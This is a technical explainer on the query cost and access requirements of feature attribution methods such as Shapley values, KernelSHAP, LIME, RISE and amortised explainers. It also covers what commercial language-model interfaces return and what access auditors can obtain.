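# Query cost and access requirements of black-box and amortised feature attribution

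## What a feature attribution is and what it costs to compute

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, showing how much each contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The features can be columns in a table, patches of an image or words in a prompt. Developers use attributions to debug models and to look for reliance on a protected characteristic such as sex. Regulators also want explanations. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point to European data-protection law and the notices that American credit law requires.

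The target model is the model whose output is to be explained. Many methods explain an output by removing features, rerunning the model and measuring how much the output changes. Each run on one input is a model evaluation, or query. A query-based method needs new queries for every explanation, often hundreds or thousands. An amortised explainer is a second model trained once to predict attributions, after which explaining a new input takes few or no runs with features removed.

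*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from 12 features in the 1994 United States census. Suppose such a classifier gives one person a probability of 0.8, but gives 0.2 for somebody about whom it has no information. An attribution splits the difference of 0.6 among the 12 features. Schooling and working hours might get positive scores, and age a negative one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls methods of this kind additive, because a base value plus all the scores equals the model's output, at least approximately. The split is easy in a linear model, where each feature adds its coefficient times its value, but a neural network has no such coefficient for each feature.

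### Masks, and what goes in the gaps

A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove before running the model. Most models accept only complete inputs, so removed values must be replaced with something. The census classifier, for example, cannot run on a record with the schooling column missing. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that rely on removing features, and these methods differ considerably in how they replace the removed values. The value function assigns a number, v(S), to every set S of kept features, and its definition includes the rule for filling in the rest.

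The simplest rule replaces every removed feature with a preset baseline value, such as zero or the average, so each mask takes exactly one model evaluation. However, the scores depend heavily on the baseline, and there is often no neutral choice. Chen and colleagues show this with a small linear model that includes a person's sex. With an all-zeros baseline, that feature scores 0 when male is coded as 0, but −10 when male is coded as 1 in an equivalent model that makes the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an even simpler example, a model that multiplies two features together, explained at the point (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores one half. Against (1, 0), the first feature never changes, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1.

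A second rule draws the missing values from real data. For each mask, it keeps the person's own values for the features in S, copies the others from a row of the dataset, and runs the model, then averages the outputs over many rows. This is called the marginal value function because it draws the missing features from their overall (marginal) distribution, ignoring the values of the features still present. With 100 background rows, each mask requires 100 model evaluations. Combining values from different people also produces some unrealistic inputs, such as an 18-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and the model's output on them may mean little.

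The conditional value function avoids the odd people by averaging only over values that are plausible given the kept features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Here f is the target model, x the input and X a random draw from the data. The formula is hard to compute. As Chen and colleagues point out, if one of the kept features is a height of 5.879 feet, a dataset may contain nobody else of exactly that height, which leaves only one row to average. In practice, estimating the average requires fitting a model. One option is a generative model, which generates plausible values for the missing features and requires a run of the target for each completed input. The other is a surrogate model, which learns to predict the target's output when features are missing and needs a single run per mask.

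Researchers still disagree about which of these rules is right. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional attributions still give the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. This may suit someone checking whether a model picks up a protected characteristic through correlated columns, but it will confuse someone debugging the code, for whom marginal attributions work better.

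The term "SHAP value" is also ambiguous about which rule applies. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming independent features, and then with a single average input by also assuming a linear model. Two people can therefore correctly compute SHAP values for the same prediction and get different results.

### The Shapley value, worked for three features

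Given a value function, an attribution method still has to convert its values into one score per feature. The example here uses invented figures and a version of the census classifier with only three features: schooling (1), weekly hours (2) and month of birth (3).

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

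One obvious approach is to remove one feature at a time from the full record. Removing schooling lowers the output by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. Removing hours lowers it by 0.3, and removing month of birth doesn't change it. This takes only four evaluations, but the scores add up to 0.8, more than the 0.6 gap to be explained. Adding each feature on its own to the empty record gives 0.3 for schooling and 0.1 for hours, a total of only 0.4. Both totals are wrong because schooling and hours interact. Together they raise the output by 0.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Removing features counts that 0.2 twice, and adding each on its own leaves it out.

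The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. In each order, a feature's marginal contribution is the change in v at the moment it joins. For d features in total, collecting the orders that share the same earlier arrivals S gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)\big]$$

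The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before feature i. With three features it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one feature and 1/3 when S holds two. Then:

- Schooling: 1/3 × (0.5 − 0.2) + 1/6 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 1/6 × (0.5 − 0.2) + 1/3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4
- Weekly hours: 1/3 × (0.3 − 0.2) + 1/6 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 1/6 × (0.3 − 0.2) + 1/3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.2
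- Month of birth: 1/3 × (0.2 − 0.2) + 1/6 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/6 × (0.3 − 0.3) + 1/3 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0

The three values sum to 0.6, as they should. Schooling's value is the 0.3 it contributes alone plus half of the interaction, and the value for hours is the 0.1 it contributes alone plus the other half.

Shapley's rule is the only one with all four of these properties: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes v scores zero, and adding two value functions adds their scores. That uniqueness explains much of the method's appeal, but the properties hold only relative to the value function. In the mortality example, body mass index scored above zero without violating any of them because it changed v under the conditional rule.

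### Why exact values are out of reach

The example used all eight masks and reused the same eight numbers for every feature. With d features there are 2^d masks, because each feature is either in or out. The 12-feature census classifier therefore needs 4,096 evaluations of v for one person's exact attribution. Jethani and colleagues also used a bank-marketing dataset with 17 features, which needs 131,072 evaluations. Their online news dataset has 60 features, so an exact attribution for one article would take about 37 million years at a thousand evaluations a second.

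Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for computing exact Shapley values at around 20 features. The problem is NP-hard in the general case, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to be found. Researchers still work within that limit. For example, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on estimating Shapley values, gives exact values only for its datasets with few features.

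These figures count masks, and evaluating one mask can require several runs of the model. With a marginal value function and 100 background rows, the 4,096 masks of the census classifier require roughly 410,000 model evaluations. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) formally defines a SHAP query as covering one or more completed inputs. The target model can also increase the number of runs per mask. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) deals with classifiers that combine a base model's answers over many random subsets of the input, so evaluating a single mask takes N passes of the base model. When a paper reports that a method needs 500 "samples" or "queries", the number may refer to masks or model evaluations, so the definition is worth checking.

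Computing exact Shapley values does not always take exponential time. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that knowing the structure of the value function can make exact computation feasible for any number of features. The best-known case is decision trees, where TreeSHAP computes exact values in polynomial time by following the branches. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees' structure, however. When only a model's outputs are available, one can either estimate the values from a sample of the masks or train an explainer.

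### Access and timing are different questions

A method can be both black-box and amortised, though people often contrast the two terms. A black-box method needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients or weights. "Amortised" refers to when the computation is done. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts doing the same kind of computation separately for each of many inputs with training a model to predict the results.

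An explainer can therefore be both black-box and amortised. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains one for a text classifier. It first computes Shapley estimates for a training set by querying the classifier in the usual way, then trains a BERT-type language model to reproduce those scores. The trained explainer makes one pass over a new text and sends the classifier no altered copies of it. FastSHAP, introduced by Jethani and colleagues, also needs only the target's outputs, but it learns without precomputed attributions.

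The other combinations also exist. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, is black-box and repeats its computation for every explanation. TreeSHAP does too, but it needs the model's internals. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses gradients and also requires training a surrogate beforehand. The paper describes this training as adding 1/N of its computation to each of N explanations, which is what amortising means. That share may be very large for ten explanations, but it is close to zero for ten million.

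### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The computation needed for a feature attribution can be measured in several ways. The number of queries to the target model is the natural measure when the target has a usage limit or belongs to somebody else. Each evaluation of the model counts as a query, even when one call contains many evaluations. *GRALIS* (2026) makes this distinction explicit, noting that its method batches evaluations, which reduces the number of calls but not the number of evaluations.

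Total computation also includes everything else, such as training the explainer and any work that doesn't involve the target model. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which scores how much visual concepts matter to an image classifier, reports the two parts separately. The separate figures show that explaining a second classifier on the same images and concepts takes only another 6 to 11 seconds, because the image-encoding work is reused.

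The price of an explanation depends on the number of queries when a provider hosts the model, and on the amount of computation when users run it on their own hardware. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per evaluation, an explanation that takes 4,096 evaluations costs about $4.10. Someone running the same classifier on their own idle machine pays for electricity instead. Providers of language models commonly charge by the length of the text, so a query on a long document costs more than a query on a short one.

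Users notice the waiting time per explanation, which can fall while everything else stays the same. Spreading 4,096 evaluations over 64 machines, for example, shortens the wait without reducing the number of queries. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) claims near-exact Shapley values in "logarithmic parallel time" for one special class of value functions, which refers to the wait when many processors share the work. Training an explainer shortens the wait much more. In *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time-series data, an exact calculation takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, and a learned explainer cuts this about a thousandfold.

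Timings published by Jethani and colleagues, on 2021 hardware, show that a method can explain each image much faster and still use more computing time in total. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, KernelSHAP took about 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, or 27 seconds each. FastSHAP explained the same 1,000 in 0.04 minutes, roughly 2 milliseconds each, but it first needed 694 minutes of training, so it took longer overall for that batch. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, FastSHAP's training took 146 minutes against KernelSHAP's 1,090, and FastSHAP was much faster both per image and in total.

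*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, reports that an amortised explainer takes 0.8 milliseconds per image. The paper notes that this is an average over images processed in batches, while Kernel SHAP ran on one image at a time. A user who submits a single image may therefore wait longer than 0.8 milliseconds.

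## Finding out what access you have and which methods it allows

The query counts above assume that each run of the target model returns a number, such as the census classifier's 0.8, but many users get less. A loan applicant may learn only that the bank refused, while the bank's engineers can read every coefficient in the model. The access level is what a user can obtain from the target model, and it determines which attribution methods will run and how many queries they take.

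| Access level | Attribution methods it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Final label or text | Checking whether the answer changes when features go; Shapley estimates from repeated samples | Small shifts in confidence stay hidden or take many runs to detect |
| Probabilities or log-probabilities | KernelSHAP, LIME (which fits a small linear model to the outputs on masked inputs) and other query-based estimators | From a language model, they usually cover only the text it has just written |
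| Scores for an output the user supplies | The same estimators, for any answer of any length | Every mask still needs a query |
| Gradients | Gradient maps, integrated gradients | The model must be differentiable |
| Activations and attention | Attention-based scores, activation patching | Hard to interpret without further experiments |
| Weights and structure | All of the above, plus DeepLIFT for neural networks and TreeSHAP for trees | The user needs the hardware to run the model |

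Papers often recognise only two levels of access. *EnsembleSHAP*, for example, classifies integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as white-box, and LIME and Shapley values as black-box. This division is too coarse for anyone working through a commercial interface, because the first three rows are all black-box and can differ a hundredfold in query cost. The rows also aren't strictly ordered by access. Decision trees have no useful gradients even if you have the whole model, and a language model with public weights may return only text when someone else hosts it. Amortised explainers have no row because the access they require depends on the training method.

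### When only the answer is visible

With labels alone, the value function is 1 if the model still gives the original answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the three-feature census classifier reports "high earner" only when its probability is above 0.5. Only two of the eight masks produce that label, the one that keeps schooling and hours and the one that keeps everything. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for schooling, 0.5 for hours and 0 for month of birth, whereas the probabilities gave 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The label-based values are still correct for the irrelevant feature, but they no longer show that schooling counts for twice as much as hours. Repeating the queries doesn't help, because this classifier gives the same label every time.

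Labels are more informative when the model involves some randomness. *EnsembleSHAP* explains classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of the input, and it needs only the label for each subset. To score a word, it takes the subsets that contain the word, finds the fraction that produced the winning label, and divides that fraction by the number of words. The classifier has already computed these labels for its vote, so the explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds.

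Language models are usually random too, since they draw each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. A user who sees only text can therefore send the same masked prompt k times and count how often the answer is yes. If the true probability is p, the standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

Estimating a probability of 0.5 from 100 samples gives a standard error of 0.05. An attribution that uses 64 masks then takes 6,400 generations, compared with 64 if the interface returned the probability. Even 100 samples per mask may be too few, because attributions depend on differences between masks. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a feature that moves the probability by 0.05 could not be reliably detected. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes 5,000 samples per mask, or 320,000 generations.

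Allocating queries better can reduce the number needed. Estimators that average marginal contributions also average out the sampling noise, so if the value function is the probability itself, 6,400 random masks sampled once each will usually give better Shapley estimates than 64 masks sampled 100 times each. This doesn't work when the value function is a log-probability, because a single yes or no has no useful logarithm.

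Two papers from outside feature attribution suggest realistic sample sizes. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) checks whether companies hosting a language model serve the one they advertise. It sends each of its 12 test prompts 50 times and compares the output counts with reference probabilities. It relies on counts because the host controls any log-probabilities it returns. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses "attribution" to mean identifying which model wrote a text. Its test performed nearly as well with 1,000 samples as with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings may need more.

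Retrying failed queries could bias an attribution, since removing a sentence from a prompt may be what makes the model refuse. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which asks models for probability estimates, resends a query after a refusal or a malformed answer. *Ventor-QTest* avoids the problem by counting all unusable replies in a separate category.

Sampling is weakest when the model is nearly certain, which is common. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) measured the probability three open-weight models gave to "yes" when judging solutions to mathematics problems. For Gemma 3 on a set of school-level problems, the probability was within 0.02 of zero or one in 1,270 of 1,319 cases. The lowest share in any of the six tests was 68%. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.999 to 0.985, the log-odds fall sharply, from 6.9 to 4.2, but the expected number of "no" answers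 in 100 samples rises only from 0.1 to 1.5.

Asking the model how confident it is would take one call per mask instead of a hundred. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked language models to grade texts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Stated confidence did better than a log-probability method on subjective grading tasks with recent GPT models. Warning the model that it tends to be overconfident also improved calibration on all ten models in one of the tests. However, the attribution would then describe what changes the stated confidence, which may not be what changes the answer. Hsiao also tested the method for grading, where the clustering of stated confidence at round numbers matters less than it would for an attribution built from small differences.

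### Probabilities, and which answer they belong to

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token. Interfaces that return log-probabilities give one for each token the model wrote, and often those of the most likely alternatives, usually up to 20. This limit hardly matters for yes-or-no questions. *Auditing the Judge* recalculated its scores as if only the top 20 or 40 tokens were visible, and AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate right from wrong, changed by less than 0.0001. In the worst of its six tests, both verdict words were missing for 7 of 4,883 records.

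Longer answers are harder to attribute. Suppose a model answers a question about a contract in one sentence, and a user wants to know which clause the sentence depends on. The user deletes a clause and reruns the prompt. The model writes a different sentence, and the interface returns log-probabilities for that one. But attribution requires the probability of the original sentence given the shortened contract, so the table lists scores for a supplied output in a separate row.

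Anyone with the model's weights can use teacher forcing to score the original sentence given the shortened prompt. They add the sentence to the end of the prompt, run the model once, and read off the probability of each of the sentence's tokens given the ones before it. The score is the sum of the logs of these probabilities.

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used teacher forcing to study language models that choose which software tool to call. Each of their 450 tasks had eight removable pieces of context, such as the user's request, a trusted directory lookup or an outdated note. They scored three parts of the correct action (the tool's name and two of its settings) under all 256 subsets of the context. That comes to about 346,000 scores for each of the four open-weight models they studied.

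Liao and colleagues could not apply the method to closed models. It needs scores for a supplied target, but some closed interfaces return log-probabilities only for generated text. They therefore tried a weaker test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked each model whether the context supported a proposed action and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. The other closed endpoints they tried either rejected the request for log-probabilities or returned answers without usable ones.

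The weaker test gave mixed results. Liao and colleagues compared cases where the open-weight analysis had found a lot of influence from unauthorised context with cases where it had found little. On GPT-4o-mini, removing that context moved the yes-no score by an average of 3.69 in the first group and 2.98 in the second. On GPT-4o the averages were 1.41 and 1.45, so the test didn't separate the groups. GPT-4o may depend on different parts of the context than the open-weight models do, or the yes-no question may be too crude. On two open-weight models, where both measurements were possible, the influence shares from yes-no questions correlated at about 0.75 with those from direct scoring. That is good enough to find the most affected cases, but using it to rank eight pieces of context exactly would be risky.

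The alternatives require many queries. If a 50-token answer has an average probability of 0.8 per token, the model will produce that exact answer about once in 70,000 attempts, so estimating its probability by counting how often it appears is impractical. Some interfaces let the user supply the beginning of the reply and so score the answer one token at a time. This takes 50 queries per mask, or 3,200 for 64 masks, and it fails whenever the needed token isn't among the candidates the interface lists.

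### Gradients and internals

A gradient shows how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly. Someone who can't get gradients from the model can approximate them by finite differences, nudging one value at a time:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here h is a small step, and adding h times e_i changes only the i-th value. The method takes d + 1 evaluations, one for the original input and one for each of its d values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values, so computing its gradient this way takes 150,529 evaluations. With gradient access, one forward and one backward pass give the whole gradient, for roughly the computation of three forward passes. At a thousand forward passes a second, the first method takes about two and a half minutes and the second about three milliseconds.

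The gap is wider for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its input and baseline values. With 50 points, the method takes 50 forward and backward passes if you have gradient access, but about 7.5 million evaluations by finite differences. Finite differences can also fail outright if the interface rounds its probabilities. Rounding to four decimal places hides changes below 0.0001, and nudging one colour value in one pixel rarely causes a bigger change. A larger step makes the change visible but no longer measures the slope at the original image.

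In practice, users without gradients measure the effect of larger regions of the image. Dividing the same image into 196 square patches and removing each in turn takes only 197 evaluations. This measures the effect of losing each patch, which is often what users wanted to know anyway.

Finite differences don't work through a language model's text interface. The method needs small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and a user who can only enter text can't change a number in the embedding of "contract" by a thousandth.

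Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes, and attention weights are the ones that control how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Reading them adds almost no computation to a run. But a high attention weight on a word doesn't show that the output depends on that word, because later layers may not use the information or may cancel it out. Activation patching tests this dependence directly by copying an activation from a run on one version of the input into a run on another version and checking whether the output changes. The user must therefore be able to write activations as well as read them. DeepLIFT needs the whole model because it compares every unit's activation with its value on a baseline input, then passes the differences back through the layers by rules that depend on the architecture.

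### What commercial language-model interfaces return

Log-probabilities have become harder to get from the leading closed models. The table combines OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026 with Hsiao's survey of three providers. For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none", an option that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer.

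| Models | Log-probabilities of generated text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, up to 20 alternatives per token |
| GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, up to 5 alternatives |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning effort at "none" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, up to 20 alternatives |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Claude, all models | No |

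The models in the first row won't be available for long. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. It also lists the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and their separate migration guide is worth checking first. Hsiao dates Google's withdrawal to Gemini 3.0 Pro in one place and to 3.1 Pro in another.

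Turning reasoning off changes the model being explained. A reasoning model writes hidden working before its answer, and an attribution computed without that working may not apply to the answers customers receive. Even if log-probabilities were available with reasoning on, they would give only the probability of the answer after one particular piece of working. Estimating the overall probability would still take repeated runs.

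None of this gives users a score for an answer they supply themselves. The OpenAI reference describes log-probabilities for "output tokens" only. The same page lists a "prediction" parameter that accepts text the user expects in the reply, but it is meant to speed up generation and returns no probability for that text.

Other providers are less restrictive. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists interfaces that return up to 20 alternatives for DeepSeek models and for Moonshot's Kimi, hosted by Cloudflare, but warns that some endpoints for reasoning models may not return them. Radvand and colleagues also list Cohere's chat interface. Software for running open-weight models, such as NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, can return log-probabilities too.

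Access to log-probabilities can depend as much on the service you use as on the model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained them for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI cloud service because the native Gemini interface did not provide them. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, found that the reseller OpenRouter provided log-probabilities for OpenAI's models but not for most of the open-weight models it served.

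Documentation alone doesn't settle what access you have, so a short test request is worth making before planning around a method. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report receiving an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. One of them also found that a request to GPT-5.1 for alternative tokens could succeed but return no log-probabilities, because it left out the separate option that includes them in the reply. A script that checks only for errors would not detect that they were missing.

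### Rate limits, prices and terms

Providers limit how fast customers can send queries, which affects query-based methods more than most uses. Since October 2026, OpenAI has had three usage tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and it moves customers up as they buy more credit. It rejects requests when a customer's traffic rises too quickly or when spending reaches a cap the customer has set. A program that suddenly sends thousands of masked prompts is likely to have requests rejected for the first reason, so it should start slowly and wait before retrying.

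Rate limits are usually inconvenient but not prohibitive. *Dutch Books for Language Models* sent 345,500 requests to an open-weight model hosted by Groq and had to resend 4,114 of them (about 1.2%), roughly half because of rate limits.

The price is easier to predict. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With a 1,000-token prompt and 200 tokens of reasoning and answer per generation, 6,400 generations cost about $25.60 and 64 cost about 26 cents. Identical repeats can cost less, because OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached input. On some models, customers can also get 30% or 40% off the token price by accepting a two-hour or eight-hour window. Where a model supports it, one request can return up to 128 replies, so 64 requests could collect all 6,400 samples, though the customer still pays for every token generated.

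Terms of use matter mainly if you want to train a model on the outputs you collect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had clauses against using their models' outputs to develop competing models. An explainer that only predicts importance scores doesn't look much like a competing model, but a stand-in trained to reproduce a closed model's answers looks more like one. The wording differs between providers and between consumer and business terms, so the current contract is worth reading before you train either.

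Customers also can't stop the provider from changing the model. *LLMbench* notes that providers update weights, safety filters and routing without publishing full details, sometimes under the same version name. If that happens halfway through a run, the outputs for the masked prompts come from two different models. Repeating the unmasked prompt at the start and end of the run is a check that takes few extra queries, but it will only catch large changes.

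### Developers, customers and auditors

The developer of a model normally has every type of access listed in the first table and can choose a method on its merits. A customer of a closed language model has the type in the first row and sometimes the one in the second. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as its developer and is limited mostly by hardware.

An outside auditor has no standard level of access. Without an agreement, the auditor has the same access as any customer and may have to run 6,400 generations where the developer's staff would run 64. The developer can offer to compute the attributions itself, but then the auditor has to trust its choice of baseline and value function. Alternatively, the developer can run the auditor's code on its own machines and return only the scores. This lets the auditor use gradients or supplied-output scores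 without the weights leaving the company, but the auditor still has to trust the developer to run the code on the right model.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. For an evaluation, the Commission may request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry it out. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from August 2026.

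Article 92 doesn't mention log-probabilities, gradients or weights, though "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover them. An ordinary API key would give the Commission's experts only the access any customer has, so a request meant to support attribution would have to specify what the method needs, such as scores for a supplied output. Article 92 gives this power only to the Commission, so a private auditor, or a company that merely uses the model, has to negotiate for access.

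## Counting the model evaluations a query-based method uses

Occlusion, LIME, RISE, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP all need only a score from the target model, but on the same image one may take 197 evaluations and another 8,000.

The comparison again uses the photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. The target model is an image classifier, and the output is its probability for "dog". Removed patches turn grey, so each mask takes one evaluation. Exact Shapley values would need 2^196 masks, a 60-digit number.

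### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, which moves a grey square across a photograph and records the classifier's output at each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball".

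*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the procedure as an algorithm. The algorithm runs the model on the intact image to get a probability p. It then covers each region in turn, runs the model again to get a new probability p′, and gives the region a score of 1 − p′/p, the fraction of the probability lost. Finally, it rescales the scores so that they sum to one. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and 0.6 with the nose covered, the nose scores one third before rescaling.

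With d features this takes d + 1 evaluations, so the 196 patches take 197. The regions can also overlap. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, tested a square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time. The square fits in 21 positions across and 21 down, so this version takes 442 evaluations, including one of the intact image.

Occlusion involves no random choices, so it gives the same scores every time if the model is deterministic. However, it never covers two regions together. If the photograph shows two dogs, covering either one leaves the other in view, and both may score close to zero. The other four methods avoid this by hiding many parts at once.

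### LIME

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple linear formula. It hides a random selection of features, runs the model on the result, and repeats this many times. It then gives each masked input a weight according to how similar it is to the original and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert and colleagues write the fitting step as

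$$\min_{a}\; \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(f(x_S) - a_0 - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(a)$$

where f(x_S) is the output with only the features in S kept, a_0 is a base value and a_i is the score of feature i. The weight π(S) is the similarity weight, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the linear model simple.

The number of evaluations equals the number of samples, which the user chooses. The Python LIME package's documentation gives defaults of 1,000 samples for images and 5,000 for tables and text, and the first sample is the original input. These defaults don't depend on the number of features. For the 196 patches, fitting 197 coefficients to 1,000 samples gives about five samples per coefficient. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) used the same ratio to test LIME in *ShapBPT*, with one image region for every five evaluations.

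LIME normally divides an image into superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels, though users can supply their own division. The R version on CRAN uses 50 superpixels by default, so its 1,000 samples provide about 20 per coefficient.

### RISE

RISE works only with random masks and a weighted average. Petsiuk and colleagues designed it for images, and their procedure has four steps:

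1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones at random, with equal chances of each.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that the edges are soft, and crop a 224 by 224 mask from it at a random position.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the areas where the mask is low, and run the model.
4. After N masks, average them with each mask weighted by the model's score, and divide by the average mask value.

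The masks use a coarse grid and soft edges because switching single pixels on and off can change a classifier's output erratically and creates so many possible masks that a good estimate would need far more samples.

RISE takes N evaluations, one for each mask. Petsiuk and colleagues chose N by experiment for each classifier, using 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The 196 patches don't affect N, because RISE uses its own grid and returns a score for every pixel. A user who wants patch scores can average the pixel scores in each patch.

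The scores also mean something different from Shapley values. *Explaining by Removing* explains that, apart from the blending, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it. In the three-feature census example, with all eight masks equally likely, this gives 0.65 for schooling, 0.55 for hours and 0.45 for month of birth. The order is right, but month of birth is irrelevant, and its score is just the average output over all eight masks. RISE scores are therefore useful for comparing regions of one image, but they don't divide up the model's output.

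### Permutation sampling

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added. Permutation sampling estimates this average from a few random orders. For an image, it first runs the model on an entirely grey version. It then restores the patches one at a time in a random order, running the model after each and crediting that patch with the change in output. It repeats this with new orders and averages each patch's credits.

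*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the count as md + 1 for m orders of d features. All orders begin with the same grey image, which needs only one evaluation, and each order then takes d more. With 12 orders, the number the paper uses to produce training data for amortised explainers, the 196 patches take 12 × 196 + 1 = 2,353 evaluations. All orders also end with the same complete image, so a program that stores that result saves 11 evaluations.

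The credits within one order always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the complete image and the grey one, so the averages do too, even if the user samples only one order.

The Python package SHAP goes through each random order forwards and then in reverse. In the census example, if the order is hours, schooling, month of birth, the output goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, so hours gets 0.1, schooling 0.5 and month of birth 0. In reverse, the output goes from 0.2 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so month of birth gets 0, schooling 0.3 and hours 0.3. The averages are 0.4 for schooling, 0.2 for hours and 0 for month of birth, which are the exact Shapley values. According to the package's documentation, one pass in each direction gives exact values for any model whose features interact only in pairs. An image classifier almost certainly has more complicated interactions, so it needs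 more passes.

SHAP's older interface for this method makes 10 of these two-way passes by default. Each pass takes 2 × (d + 1) evaluations, or 394 for the 196 patches, so the default total is 3,940. ModelOriented, which publishes R packages for explaining models, counts 2d + 1 evaluations, or 393, for the same kind of pass because it counts the turning point once.

Other software lets the number of evaluations vary. The R function *permshap* computes exact values for up to 8 features, which takes at most 256 masks. With more features, it keeps sampling until the scores are precise enough, so a user paying per query should limit the number of passes.

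### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but it does so by fitting a linear model, as LIME does. It samples masks, runs the model on each, and finds the scores that best reproduce the outputs. The difference is in the weights. Covert and colleagues give the weight of a set S as

$$\mu(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

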